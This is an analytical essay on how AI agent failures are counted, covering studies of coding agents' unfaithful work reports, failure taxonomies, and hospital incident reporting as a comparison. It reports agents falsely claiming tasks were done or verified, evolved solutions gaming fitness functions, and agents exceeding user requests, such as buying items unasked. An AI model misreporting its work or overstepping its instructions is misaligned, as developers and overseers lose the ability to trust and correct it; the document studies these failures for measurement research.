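Some researchers collect failures from colleagues without trying to estimate how often failures occur. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known example. In digital evolution, a program copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps those that do best, much as a breeder selects animals. Researchers usually define "best" with a formula called a fitness function. For a walking robot, the formula might measure the distance covered before falling, which a very tall robot could maximise by toppling over.

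Lehman and colleagues wanted to preserve stories of experiments that had turned out unexpectedly. Researchers told such stories at conferences but seldom published them, because they regarded the surprises as bugs to fix or distractions from the original question. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and selected 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They made the contributors of the selected stories co-authors.

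The collection sorts the stories into four groups. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted. In the second, evolution exploited an unknown bug in the software or hardware. The other two contain solutions better than the researchers had thought possible and solutions that resembled those found in nature. Only the first two groups resemble AI failures, so even a complete count of the stories would include some that are not failures.

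Every selection stage favoured memorable cases. A researcher had to be on a mailing list, remember a surprising result and think it worth sending, and the organisers then chose about a third of the submissions. The offer of co-authorship gave people another reason to contribute. The stories are still good evidence that such failures occur, since they are first-hand accounts and the organisers describe the collection as fact-checked. The collection also brought together problems that published papers had largely left out, which helps researchers who want to know what can go wrong with a fitness function.

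The 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected represent the work of more than 50 researchers, so the surprises were not confined to one laboratory. They write that the variety of the anecdotes shows how common such results are in practice, but nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, so the anecdotes don't show how often surprises occur.

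## Coding agents' false work reports, counted from complaints and from a random sample

Lehman and colleagues had no count of the experiments that went as planned. Coding agents leave better evidence because their session logs record successes as well as failures. Researchers can therefore study the same failure through both developers' complaints and a random sample of sessions. Two related studies have done this for false work reports, in which a coding agent claims to have done or checked something but its own records don't support the claim. Developers who delegate a task often read only the agent's report, so a false one can lead them to accept unfinished work.

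### What developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Of these, 14,789 were chat histories that developers had published with a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions whose developers had opted into public logging. Some agents worked inside a code editor and others from the command line.

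The study counts a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or objected during the conversation, so it misses cases where the developer quietly repaired the code or threw it away. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session and recorded every apparent breakdown with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it discarded records that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93 percent to be genuine. They also rated how completely the method had covered 30 sessions, giving it an average of 1.77 out of 2. Failures that drew no complaint cannot lower that rating, because it measures how well the method finds complaints.

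Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 percent of the episodes, or about 3,640. The share was higher on the command line (26.66 percent) than in code editors (20.36 percent). In one episode, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was complete and working. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, they got an error about a missing database column.

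Between February 2025 and April 2026, self-reporting problems grew as a share of all complaints, while complaints of every kind became rarer per developer message. The share can grow even if agents misreport their work less often, as long as other complaints fall faster. Part of the growth may also come from command-line sessions being concentrated in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed command-line and other sessions separately, the share rose in each group, but not by a statistically significant amount. If command-line sessions went from 10 to 70 percent of all episodes, the overall share would rise from 21 to 25 percent with no change in either group's share.

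Tang and colleagues warn that developers tend to object when an agent breaks an explicit rule or does more than they asked, but may fix a small coding error themselves without comment. The warning doesn't specify how reliably false work reports draw objections, and that probably varies widely. A false claim that a button works is exposed the first time someone clicks it, but a false claim about the cause of an old bug may never be tested.

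### Errors that the agent admitted

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) began with 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations of inaccurate self-reporting. To get reliable examples, they kept only cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims from 297 cases. They classified 339 of these and set aside the other 56 because the records did not show the state of the work. Two authors coded the claims independently, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757 across eleven subtypes.

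| Category | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | The agent claimed that a tool prints no completion message in test mode, but it does |
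| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported a healthy deployment, but the health check was for an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a claim can belong to several categories. Many of the false claims accompanied real work. For example, the agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests.

This set is more trustworthy than the original annotations but also more selective, since it leaves out errors that an agent denied and those with poor records. Dealing with each error took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded computing time. These averages apply only to errors that somebody challenged. Multiplying them by the total number of false reports would be a mistake, because an unnoticed error takes no time to discuss and may do its damage much later.

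Selection also affects the finding that developers were more often dissatisfied in these cases. A model-assisted review labelled 40 percent of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 18 percent of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Some of that gap is inevitable because a case had to include an objection to qualify. The figure was still 31 percent after excluding the first objections, so the dissatisfaction continued, though the failing software may have caused some of it.

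### A random sample of work reports

For their second study, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and selected one work report from each, whether or not the developer had complained. Thirty-three sessions yielded no report. Of the 467 reports selected, 16 were outside the study's scope and 16 remained unresolved, which left 435.

One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records up to that point, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it clearly went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. An unfaithful claim can still be true, as when an agent correctly guesses the cause of a bug but presents the guess as a finding.

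Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim. The standard error is √(0.3724 × 0.6276 / 435), or about 2.3 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 33 to 42 percent.

That interval assumes the reports are independent. Tang and colleagues' SWE-chat sessions came from only 198 repositories, so many of the sampled reports probably share a repository. Problems also tend to persist within a repository. After a session with a problem, the next session also had a problem 52 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent after a session without one. If the reports came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the 435 reports would give only as much information as about 242 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 31 and 43 percent.

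The 16 unresolved reports add an uncertainty that a larger sample would not remove. If k reports are unfaithful out of n judged, and u remain unresolved, the share among all of them lies between

k / (n + u) and (k + u) / (n + u)

The share would be 35.9 percent (162 of 451) if none of the 16 reports contained an unfaithful claim, and 39.5 percent (178 of 451) if all of them did. The scope of these 16 reports remained unresolved, so some may not belong in the study, but leaving those out would still give a share between the two bounds. Adding sampling error at both ends widens the range to roughly 31 to 44 percent.

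These are worst-case bounds, like those from Manski's method for the hypothetical 10,000 runs, but far narrower. Nobody examined most of the SWE-chat reports, but those were left out at random, so ordinary sampling error covers them, and only the 16 need a worst-case assumption. If the 33 sessions without a selected report actually contained one, the bounds would widen to 33.5 and 43.6 percent.

Unsettled claims in the 435 reports could matter more. A report stays in the denominator even if some of its claims could not be settled from the records, but it counts as unfaithful only if another claim was identifiably unfaithful. Yang and colleagues do not give the number of reports with unsettled claims. If 27 of the 273 reports without an identified problem contained an unsettled claim that was unfaithful, the share of unfaithful reports would rise to 43 percent.

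The sample is good evidence that unfaithful claims were common in these sessions and that developers' complaints weren't just about a few rare cases. It is weaker evidence about harm, because it counts minor and serious false claims the same. One agent reported adding "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button, and that counts as much as a false claim about a security fix.

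### Why the detector could not read the complaints

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program based on GPT-6 Astra, and tested it on the randomly sampled reports. The program received each report and the record of the work before it, but nothing that came afterwards, such as a developer's objection or an agent's admission.

A useful detector has to work when the report arrives, before anyone can object. If the detector had access to the later conversation, it could also have scored well just by looking for angry replies. It would then have missed the errors that developers overlooked, which a complaint count also misses.

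The authors who labelled the random sample likewise used only records from before each report. This let them judge reports with and without complaints on the same kind of evidence, but it also excluded useful evidence, since a complaint can expose an error that a careful reading of the log misses. The developer found the missing column in task 211 only when using the feature, and an annotator limited to the earlier records might have accepted the agent's claim.

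FaithDetector found 87 percent of the claims that the authors had labelled unfaithful, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged had that label. The same model, given only a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims, found 60 percent, and 79 percent of the claims it flagged had that label. The test covered 2,356 claims with a definite label, and the published percentages imply that about 484 of them were labelled unfaithful.

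These results imply that FaithDetector raised about 463 alarms. That is close to the true count of 484 because its false alarms nearly offset the errors it missed. The simpler method raised about 367, which would understate the count by 24 percent. Anyone using software to count failures in millions of sessions therefore needs a labelled random sample first, to find out how far the software's false alarms offset the errors it misses.

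This test could also miss false claims that are missing from the complaints. FaithDetector follows the categories that Yang and colleagues derived from admitted errors. If developers never notice a certain kind of false claim, the categories may omit it, and the researchers could also have overlooked it in the random sample. They acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector.

### Why the complaints cannot be divided by the prevalence

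The number of complaints and the prevalence in the random sample count different things, so comparing them does not show how often developers object to a false report.

| Figure | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 22.58% | Episodes of inaccurate self-reporting | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected |
| 69.3% | Claims that overstated success | 339 claims that an agent admitted and the authors could classify |
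| 37.24% | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 randomly sampled reports |
| About 21% | Unfaithful claims | 2,356 claims from the sampled reports |

A session can contain many work reports, each report can make many claims, and a single complaint can concern several claims. Suppose that all 1,221 annotations came from the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions, that each concerned a different report, and that 37.24 percent of reports were unfaithful. With one report per session, there would be about 2,154 unfaithful reports, and developers would have objected to 57 percent of them. With five reports per session, there would be about 10,772, and developers would have objected to 11 percent. Because the result depends so heavily on the assumed number of reports per session, it can't establish how attentive developers are.

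Even within the random sample, the failure rate depends on whether researchers count claims or reports. If unfaithful claims were spread evenly at 21 percent, a report with the average of about six claims would contain at least one nearly three-quarters of the time. The observed share of reports is only half that because the unfaithful claims cluster. Fifty-seven reports, 13 percent of the sample, contained three or more each, and together they account for at least two-thirds of the 484 unfaithful claims. An agent that writes longer reports will also tend to do worse when researchers count reports, even if its claims are just as reliable.

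Yang and colleagues published the number of unfaithful claims in each of the 435 randomly sampled reports, but not a breakdown by type. Readers therefore cannot tell whether complaints distort the mix of errors as well as their number. Overstated success, for example, makes up 69.3 percent of admitted errors, but the paper does not give its share in ordinary sessions.

The mix of errors probably differs between the complaints and the random sample. A developer soon discovers that a supposedly finished feature does not work, but is less likely to notice that the agent has misidentified the cause of a fault. If overstated success were 2.25 times as likely as other errors to be selected, a true share of 50 percent would appear as 69 percent under the formula for unequal response. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on challenges and admissions may have altered their category frequencies.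 Classifying the unfaithful claims in the random sample by the same scheme would be the most useful addition to the replication package they released.

### Biases that random sampling left in place

A random sample represents only the collection it comes from. SWE-chat consists of sessions in public repositories whose developers installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the results. Yang and colleagues describe these developers as early adopters, and their dataset excludes companies' private code. Sessions that a developer abandoned may have left no published log, so the worst interactions could be missing. Claude models produced 94.9 percent of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues annotated, and the sessions date from January to April 2026. The 37.24 percent figure therefore applies mainly to Claude models from those months, used by developers who were unusually open about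 their work.

Choosing one report per session also gives each session equal weight, however many reports it contains. In an invented example, 80 short sessions contain one report each, and 30 percent of those reports are unfaithful. The other 20 sessions are long and contain 16 reports each, and 60 percent of those are unfaithful. Sampling one report per session would on average give an estimate of 36 percent unfaithful, but 54 percent of all the reports are. Weighting each sampled report by the number of reports in its session would correct this.

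The sample also leaves out sessions that Yang and colleagues had already used to develop their methods, presumably including those behind the 297 admitted cases. Leaving those out would lower the prevalence slightly. If the cases came from 297 of the 5,785 sessions, and each session would have contributed an unfaithful report, including them would raise the figure from 37 to 40 percent.

The labels are a larger concern. For the admitted errors, two authors worked independently and then compared results. For the random sample, one author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, and the paper gives no measure of agreement between them. People who check an existing label may be inclined to accept it. Blinding the second author to the first author's labels would prevent this. If the first author wrongly faulted one in ten sound reports and missed no unsound ones, and the second author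 corrected nothing, the true prevalence of unsound reports would be 30 percent. That error is larger than the gap between the bounds for the 16 unresolved reports, and no confidence interval accounts for it.

Yang and colleagues say their figure describes the sampled reports and is "not a corpus-wide prevalence estimate". The unequal weights and uncertain labels justify interpreting it more cautiously than is usual for a random sample.

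### The gap that hospital researchers measured

Neither study of coding agents shows how many of the failures found in the random sample had already drawn a complaint. Hospital researchers have measured this for patient harm. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) examined 795 randomly selected records of adults admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004. Reviewers searched each record for triggers, such as an abnormal test result or the use of an antidote, and investigated whether medical care had injured the patient. Physicians made the final judgement.

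This record review found 354 harmful events, an automated check of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four. Classen and colleagues give a combined total of 393, of which voluntary reports make up 1 percent. That total is the exact sum of the three counts, so either no two methods found the same event or the total counts some events twice. Double counting would hardly change the voluntary reports' share, because even four out of 354 is only 1.1 percent.

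These hospitals had to have strong safety programmes to be selected, so neglect is an unlikely explanation. At one of them, a team set a reference standard by examining all the available information about the same patients. The record review had identified 95 percent of the patients with at least one harmful event, and voluntary reporting had identified none. The results also depend on the unit counted, as they do for work reports. There were 49 events per 100 admissions, but only 33 percent of admissions involved any, because some patients suffered several.

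HHS OIG's 2012 estimate of 14 percent comes from a more representative sample. The agency drew 785 Medicare patients at random from nearly a million discharged in October 2008, and excluded five whose hospitals were under investigation. Physicians found 302 harmful events in the records of the other 780. HHS OIG then described each event to the hospital and asked whether staff had reported it. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had reports of 40 of them. The estimate's confidence interval runs from 10 to 18 percent. The nine events without an answer make little difference, since the unweighted share would be 13 percent if staff had reported none of them and 16 percent if they had reported all nine.

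Because HHS OIG traced individual events, it could also calculate a reporting probability for each kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Events found in records | Events reported by staff | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Less severe pressure ulcer | 19 | 5 | 26% |
| Delirium or other mental change from medication | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| Excess intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 | 0% |
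| All harmful events | 293 | 40 | 14% |

Falls made up less than 2 percent of the events but 12.5 percent of the reports. Excess fluid caused 8 percent of the events but appeared in none of the reports. Some of these numbers are very small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why all five falls were reported and none of the 24 excess-fluid events were. Administrators worried that such reports would draw resources towards preventing falls and away from harms that develop slowly, such as blood clots.

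Staff reported the more serious events about as rarely as those that caused temporary harm, 13 percent compared with 14 percent. They reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. Staff tended to report what they recognised as an incident, and a fall is easy to recognise. A collection of AI failures may likewise miss most of the grave ones.

The difference between 1 and 14 percent probably has several causes. The two studies covered different patients and hospitals, and HHS OIG also accepted reports from specialised records such as infection logs. The general reporting systems alone held 29 of the 293 events, or 10 percent. HHS OIG cautions that hospitals may have failed to find or disclose some reports after two years, which would make its estimate too low.

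In the later sample, hospitals captured about half of harmful events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that they captured these 94 events most often by reviewing medical records (54 percent) or monitoring patients in real time (40 percent), so the finding doesn't mean that staff had become much readier to report. As its title indicates, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that few of the captured events reached the authorities, so a collection built from official notifications would be even smaller.

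These percentages do not apply to coding agents. A nurse has to fill in a form, while a developer only has to type a sentence into an open conversation, which also takes much less effort than posting a screenshot on X. Developers may therefore object to a far larger share of the failures they meet. Researchers could use the same method to measure that share, by reading the rest of each session that produced one of the 162 unfaithful reports and counting how many of the developers objected. They would first have to restore the sessions that Yang and colleagues excluded, because those are the most likely to contain an objection.

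## Held-out cases as a test of agent failure taxonomies

Like the categories behind Yang and colleagues' detector, any taxonomy of failures can miss kinds that its original cases didn't include. Researchers usually build one by labelling each case in a collection of failures, then merging, splitting and redefining the labels until they cover every case. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, went through more than sixteen rounds of revision before settling on 12 categories. After that much revision, the categories are bound to fit the original cases.

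A held-out collection is a fairer test of a taxonomy than the cases used to build it. Researchers freeze the categories, gather new cases under a rule set in advance, and count the ones that don't fit. Otherwise, they could stretch a definition to fit an awkward case or leave the case out as irrelevant.

Even a fair test is easy to pass if the categories are broad. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compares eight fixed categories with narrower groups that software formed from the same 961 agent failures. The category for incomplete work contained 264 failures, which came from 163 of the narrower groups. Earlier drafts of *Harness-IF* (2026), a study of how well coding agents follow instructions, used twelve categories. One was a catch-all, which guarantees that every case fits somewhere, and it held 19.2 percent of failures.

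### Where the held-out cases come from

The simplest method is to set aside a random part of the collection before building the taxonomy. Testing the categories on that part shows whether they suit only the cases that the researchers read. A random split can't reveal failures that never entered the collection, because both parts went through the same filters.

Researchers can also collect newer cases from the same source. These may include failures that didn't exist when they built the taxonomy, such as those of a new type of agent, but the reporting bias stays the same.

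The most demanding test uses cases that other people gathered from a different source, since these can include failures missing from the first source. For example, researchers could apply a taxonomy built from complaints to complete session logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early taxonomy that omitted the failures that dominated the project's own logs. However, a poor fit is harder to interpret when the sources differ, because the new cases may come from systems the taxonomy was never meant to cover.

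### A taxonomy tested on later research papers

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) tested their taxonomy on later cases from the same source. In an agentic workflow, a language model plans a task, uses tools and revises its work based on the results. Li and colleagues drafted categories from 397 failure records in the research literature, then applied them to 1,196 failure episodes from 467 GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) in 229 repositories. The final taxonomy has 65 failure types.

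The GitHub episodes were at first a held-out set from a different source, but that changed when Li and colleagues added types for recurring failures that the draft taxonomy didn't cover. The paper doesn't report how many episodes failed to fit the draft, which would have been the most informative result. One type, for badly formatted input, contains 65 GitHub episodes but no literature records, so the draft probably had no specific type for about 5 percent of the GitHub episodes.

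The two sources contain very different mixes of failures. An API, in the table below, is an interface through which one program uses another.

| Failure | Share of 397 literature records | Share of 1,196 GitHub episodes |
|---|---|---|
| An external API or tool failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The agent misinterpreted what it perceived | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| The agent planned badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
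| Any failure while carrying out the task | 30.7% | 77.3% |

The gap of 46.6 percentage points in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 39 to 54 points, after allowing for similarities within each repository and paper. The gap remained above 43 points when Li and colleagues left out the ten largest repositories.

Li and colleagues nevertheless interpret the contrast as reflecting which failures are visible in each source rather than how often failures occur. They cite differences in reporting incentives, search methods and how easily people can observe an agent's intermediate decisions. A failed API call usually produces an error message that a developer can paste into an issue, while a bad plan may produce only a disappointing result. Researchers have little reason to write a paper about a brief service outage. The GitHub search terms also included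 "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool", which favour failures during execution.

GitHub has 315 API or tool failures and 8 planning failures, a ratio of about 39 to 1. The literature has 11 and 32, or about 1 to 3. If both sources drew on the same underlying failures, the probability of reporting an API failure, relative to that of reporting a planning failure, would have to be about 115 times as high on GitHub as in the literature to explain the whole contrast. Some of the contrast may instead come from differences between the systems researchers study and those developers maintain. The counts can't separate these explanations, and the true ratio for agents in general could lie outside the range between these two figures.

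For the held-out test, Li and colleagues froze the taxonomy and repeated their literature search with the same criteria, covering July 2025 to September 24, 2026. Twelve studies qualified and yielded 69 failure records, of which 68 (98.6 percent) fitted an existing type. The exception concerned "context collapse", which usually means that an agent loses details as it repeatedly rewrites its own notes. It was a candidate for a new specific type but didn't require a new broad category.

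With one misfit in 69 held-out records, the true misfit rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 8 percent, and the range should be wider because the records come from only 12 studies. Some of the other 68 records may fit only loosely. The taxonomy includes general types for failures whose source is clear but whose mechanism isn't, and one of these types contains 6.4 percent of the GitHub episodes. Li and colleagues don't report how many held-out records they assigned to general types.

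The test also covered only the literature. GitHub supplied three-quarters of the evidence, but Li and colleagues didn't test the frozen taxonomy on later GitHub episodes.

Li and colleagues also found that an earlier taxonomy, MAST, fit the GitHub episodes poorly. MAST has 14 failure modes and was built from logs of systems in which several agents work together. When Li and colleagues matched their own types to MAST's, 63 percent of the episodes belonged to types without a counterpart. They then examined 50 random episodes individually and judged that 39 of them (78 percent) could not be expressed in MAST. Much of the mismatch comes from a difference in scope, since MAST was designed for coordination between agents and makes finer distinctions there. The judgments may also be biased, because Li and colleagues were assessing a rival to their own taxonomy.

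### What zero misfits in 23 incidents can show

Wang and colleagues built their taxonomy from 695 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, a similar public catalogue. Their categories describe how interactions between people and AI agents broke down. For example, "boundary violation" means the agent did more than the user had asked, and "no timely intervention" means the user saw the problem but had no chance to stop it.

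The researchers found candidate incidents by searching for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". To check what this search had missed, they drew 280 records at random from the 2,775 it had not selected. Twenty-three met their criteria, and all of them fit the existing categories.

Because the sample was random, it also gives an estimate of how many incidents the search missed. If 8.2 percent of the unselected records qualify, the two databases contain about 228 more incidents, and the search found roughly three-quarters of the total. This estimate covers only incidents already in the databases.

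Wang and colleagues conclude that the taxonomy was saturated, meaning that further cases would not add categories. Twenty-three cases are too few to establish that. If a share m of incidents don't fit, the chance that n randomly chosen incidents all fit is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of m for which this chance falls to 5 percent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 23, the limit is 12.2 percent, so as many as 28 of the estimated 228 missed incidents could need a new category. Wang and colleagues would have needed 299 incidents with no misfits to bring the limit below 1 percent.

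A common shortcut is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It puts the upper limit at 3/n, or 13 percent here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, so the exact formula is the better choice for 23 incidents. The exact formula also works for other confidence levels, an advantage that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* highlights for calculations of this kind. At 99 percent confidence, the limit for 23 incidents is 18 percent.

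Wang and colleagues may have been able to run a much stronger test. They first drafted categories from a random subset of 200 incidents, so the other 495 could have served as a held-out set. If all 495 had fitted categories frozen at that point, the upper limit on the share of incidents that fit no category would be 0.6 percent. The paper doesn't report such a test.

These limits apply only to the kinds of incidents that reach the two databases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the databases may overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. If one kind of failure made up a fifth of all failures but was only a hundredth as likely as the others to enter a database, it would account for 0.25 percent of the recorded incidents. A random sample of 23 incidents would contain none of these failures 94 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 would contain none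 almost half the time, so the taxonomy could pass the test without a category for a fifth of all failures.

The same people decided which of the 280 records qualified and judged whether the 23 incidents fitted the categories. They excluded any failure that did not arise in the interaction between an agent and a person, so they could have excluded an unusual incident that should have counted as a misfit. Two of the authors applied the criteria consistently in an earlier check on 50 candidates (Cohen's kappa was 0.85), but two people can agree on a criterion that removes the difficult cases. Screening by someone who had not seen the categories would be safer.

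Some of the categories are also broad. Boundary violation applies to 261 of the 695 incidents, including an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot and an agent that bought eggs when a journalist had asked it to find cheap ones. Both systems did something the user hadn't requested, but requiring approval before a purchase would have prevented only the second incident.

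The same issue affects one of the paper's main findings, that all 12 categories occur both when users are involved at every step and when agents work largely on their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this partly results from how they built the taxonomy, since 453 of the 695 incidents involved low autonomy. They could test the finding by building categories from those 453 alone and applying them, unchanged, to the other 242.

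### Asking developers instead of collecting new cases

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,602 closed issues and accepted code changes from 40 open-source projects, drew a stratified random sample of 385 faults, and sorted these into 34 types. To check this taxonomy, they surveyed developers, asking them to rate the practical relevance of each type from 1 to 5 and to describe anything missing.

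The survey was emailed to leading contributors to the same 40 projects and advertised on Discord servers and Reddit forums for AI developers. The 145 respondents gave an average rating of 3.97, and three-quarters of all ratings were 4 or 5. In the written answers, 122 respondents (84 percent) indicated that the taxonomy broadly reflected their experience.

The ratings show that developers recognise the listed types, but they don't measure whether the list is complete. If Shah and colleagues had deleted half of the types at random, the average would probably have stayed close to 4. Deleting the least relevant type, faults in how a user interface displays information, would have raised it slightly. Someone can also find a type of fault plausible without ever having encountered it. Developers with less than six months' experience of agentic systems gave higher ratings than those with more than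 a year (4.13 compared with 3.91), though the difference was not statistically significant.

The way respondents were recruited limits the survey's independence. Contributors to the 40 projects may have reported or fixed some of the 385 faults themselves, so their agreement with the taxonomy could partly reflect those same faults. Shah and colleagues don't report how many developers they invited or how many respondents came from each route. People who found the taxonomy unhelpful may also have been less willing to finish a survey that asked for 34 ratings.

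The written answers were more informative because respondents could mention failures that weren't on the list. Some described agents misunderstanding one another's messages, workflows stuck waiting for human approval, and agents that kept calling a service after finishing the task. One respondent wanted a clearer distinction between badly formatted output and output that looks correct but is logically wrong, as when an agent reports success on code that doesn't compile.

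How Shah and colleagues selected faults may explain why the taxonomy doesn't represent this last problem well. They kept closed issues and accepted code changes because these provide evidence of a fault and its repair. A crash caused by an outdated software library can lead to a specific fix, but a plausible wrong answer from a language model may have no fix that a project can adopt. Shah and colleagues write that the survey increases confidence in the taxonomy's relevance but "does not establish completeness".

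A survey could provide a real held-out set if the researchers asked each developer to describe their most recent failure before showing them the taxonomy. Other people could then try to classify the answers. If all 145 cases fitted, the upper limit on the share of failures that don't fit would be 2 percent for developers like the respondents, assuming the cases were independent. Shah and colleagues could also test the taxonomy on a random sample of the roughly 13,200 items they had collected but not analysed, though this would only cover the kinds of faults that projects record and fix.

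### Coverage, consistency and failure rates

A held-out set can measure coverage, the share of new cases that fit the taxonomy. If two people classify the cases independently, it can also measure consistency, which matters because a case may fit the taxonomy without clearly fitting any one type. In Li and colleagues' study, a second annotator classified 150 of the GitHub episodes without seeing the earlier labels. Cohen's kappa for the failure type was 0.65, which implies that the two sets of labels differed for roughly three episodes in ten. Agreement was higher for Wang and colleagues' broader categories, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.93 on 139 incidents. Neither study reports agreement for its held-out cases.

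A held-out set drawn from the original source tends to reproduce that source's mix of failures. API and tool failures make up 26 percent of Li and colleagues' GitHub episodes, and another random batch collected the same way would probably contain about the same share. That would confirm the composition of the GitHub reports, but it wouldn't show how common such failures are when people use agents. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance on voluntary reports about medicines advises against using reporting rates to classify how frequent a side effect is.

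Even if a collection accurately shows what share of failures belongs to each type, it doesn't show how often each type occurs. *Harness-IF* can calculate both shares and rates because it records how many times each rule applied. Failures to do something a rule required made up 77.1 percent of all failures, while actions beyond what a rule allowed made up 20.8 percent. The failure rates were much closer, at 23.8 and 20.8 percent, because most of the rules required an action. To get a rate from a taxonomy built on complaints, researchers have to apply it to a random sample of uses, as Yang and colleagues did with work reports.

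## Blind recoding of a developer's own failure log

The kappas that Li and Wang and their colleagues report come from people labelling failures in other people's systems. Someone who built the system, wrote the fixes and hopes they worked will find it harder to label failures impartially. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) studied failures in a repository he had designed and maintained himself, and checked the labels with a blinded evaluation.

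The developer's repository holds his job applications, language study and administrative deadlines, and three AI agent tools edit it daily under one set of rules. For six weeks from 4 September 2026, his policy was to record every repeatable agent failure, its fix and the reason for the fix. He then searched the repository's history, its change logs, two audit reports and his diary, using a keyword filter and a first pass by Claude Sonnet 5.5. The search found 117 failures, and a later check added one more.

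To keep the labels consistent, he wrote a codebook with rules for assigning each failure to one of ten categories, such as stale documentation or a wrong fact stated by an agent. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled the failures again without seeing the first labels. The two passes chose the same category for 72.6 percent of failures and the same type of fix for 92.3 percent. The formula for Cohen's kappa is

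kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.65 for the category and 0.89 for the type of fix. The category figure implies chance agreement of about 22 percent. Of the 32 disagreements over category, 18 involved the catch-all "other".

### What each check could detect

Opus did not see Sonnet's labels, but it worked from Sonnet's summaries. If a summary misdescribed an incident, both passes could produce the same wrong label. Opus used the original records only to judge whether a failure had recurred after its fix, for a random sample of 30. Agreement on that question was lower, with a kappa of 0.56, and in all eight disagreements one of the two labels was "unknown".

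Hassanzadeh Aliabadi settled the disagreements himself and then compared 30 randomly chosen entries with descriptions of the incidents. All 30 had the right category and type of fix, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5 percent, and he was partly checking his own decisions.

He also tested the repository's monthly audit, in which a language model looks for stale documentation. He used a copy of the repository from just before he corrected 47 stale statements, and added 20 more errors to it, such as wrong counts and dead file paths. He hid these edits from the version-control software so that the model couldn't find them by checking which files had changed. Three Claude models each ran the audit three times.

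| Check | Result | Errors it could reveal | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second pass | Kappa 0.65 for category, 0.89 for type of fix | Inconsistent labels | Misleading summaries, unlogged failures |
| Hand check of 30 entries | No errors | Labels that contradict the description | Unlogged failures |
| 47 known stale statements | Average found per run: 26 to 50%, depending on the model | Stale statements that the audit overlooks | Stale statements that nobody has found |
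| 20 planted errors | Average found per run: 65 to 83%, depending on the model | Planted kinds of error that the audit overlooks | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

All three models found planted errors more easily than real ones, so an audit's score on planted errors overstates the share of real errors it finds. Sonnet found 80 percent of the planted errors but only about 23 of the 47 listed real stale statements per run. Dividing 23 by 0.8 would give an estimate of about 29 stale statements in total. The actual total is more than 47, because the audits also found nine that were missing from the list.

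### Failures that never entered the log

The collection omits minor mistakes that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi corrected in conversation with an agent without logging them or saving a change. Blind recoding can't recover them. If there were another 118 such mistakes and none concerned stale documentation, that category's share would fall from 41 to 20 percent, even if every existing label were correct. He had transcripts of 74 sessions, but because they contained personal data, he extracted only counts of safety checks and blocked commands. A coder with permission to read a random sample of the transcripts could have estimated how many failures the log missed.

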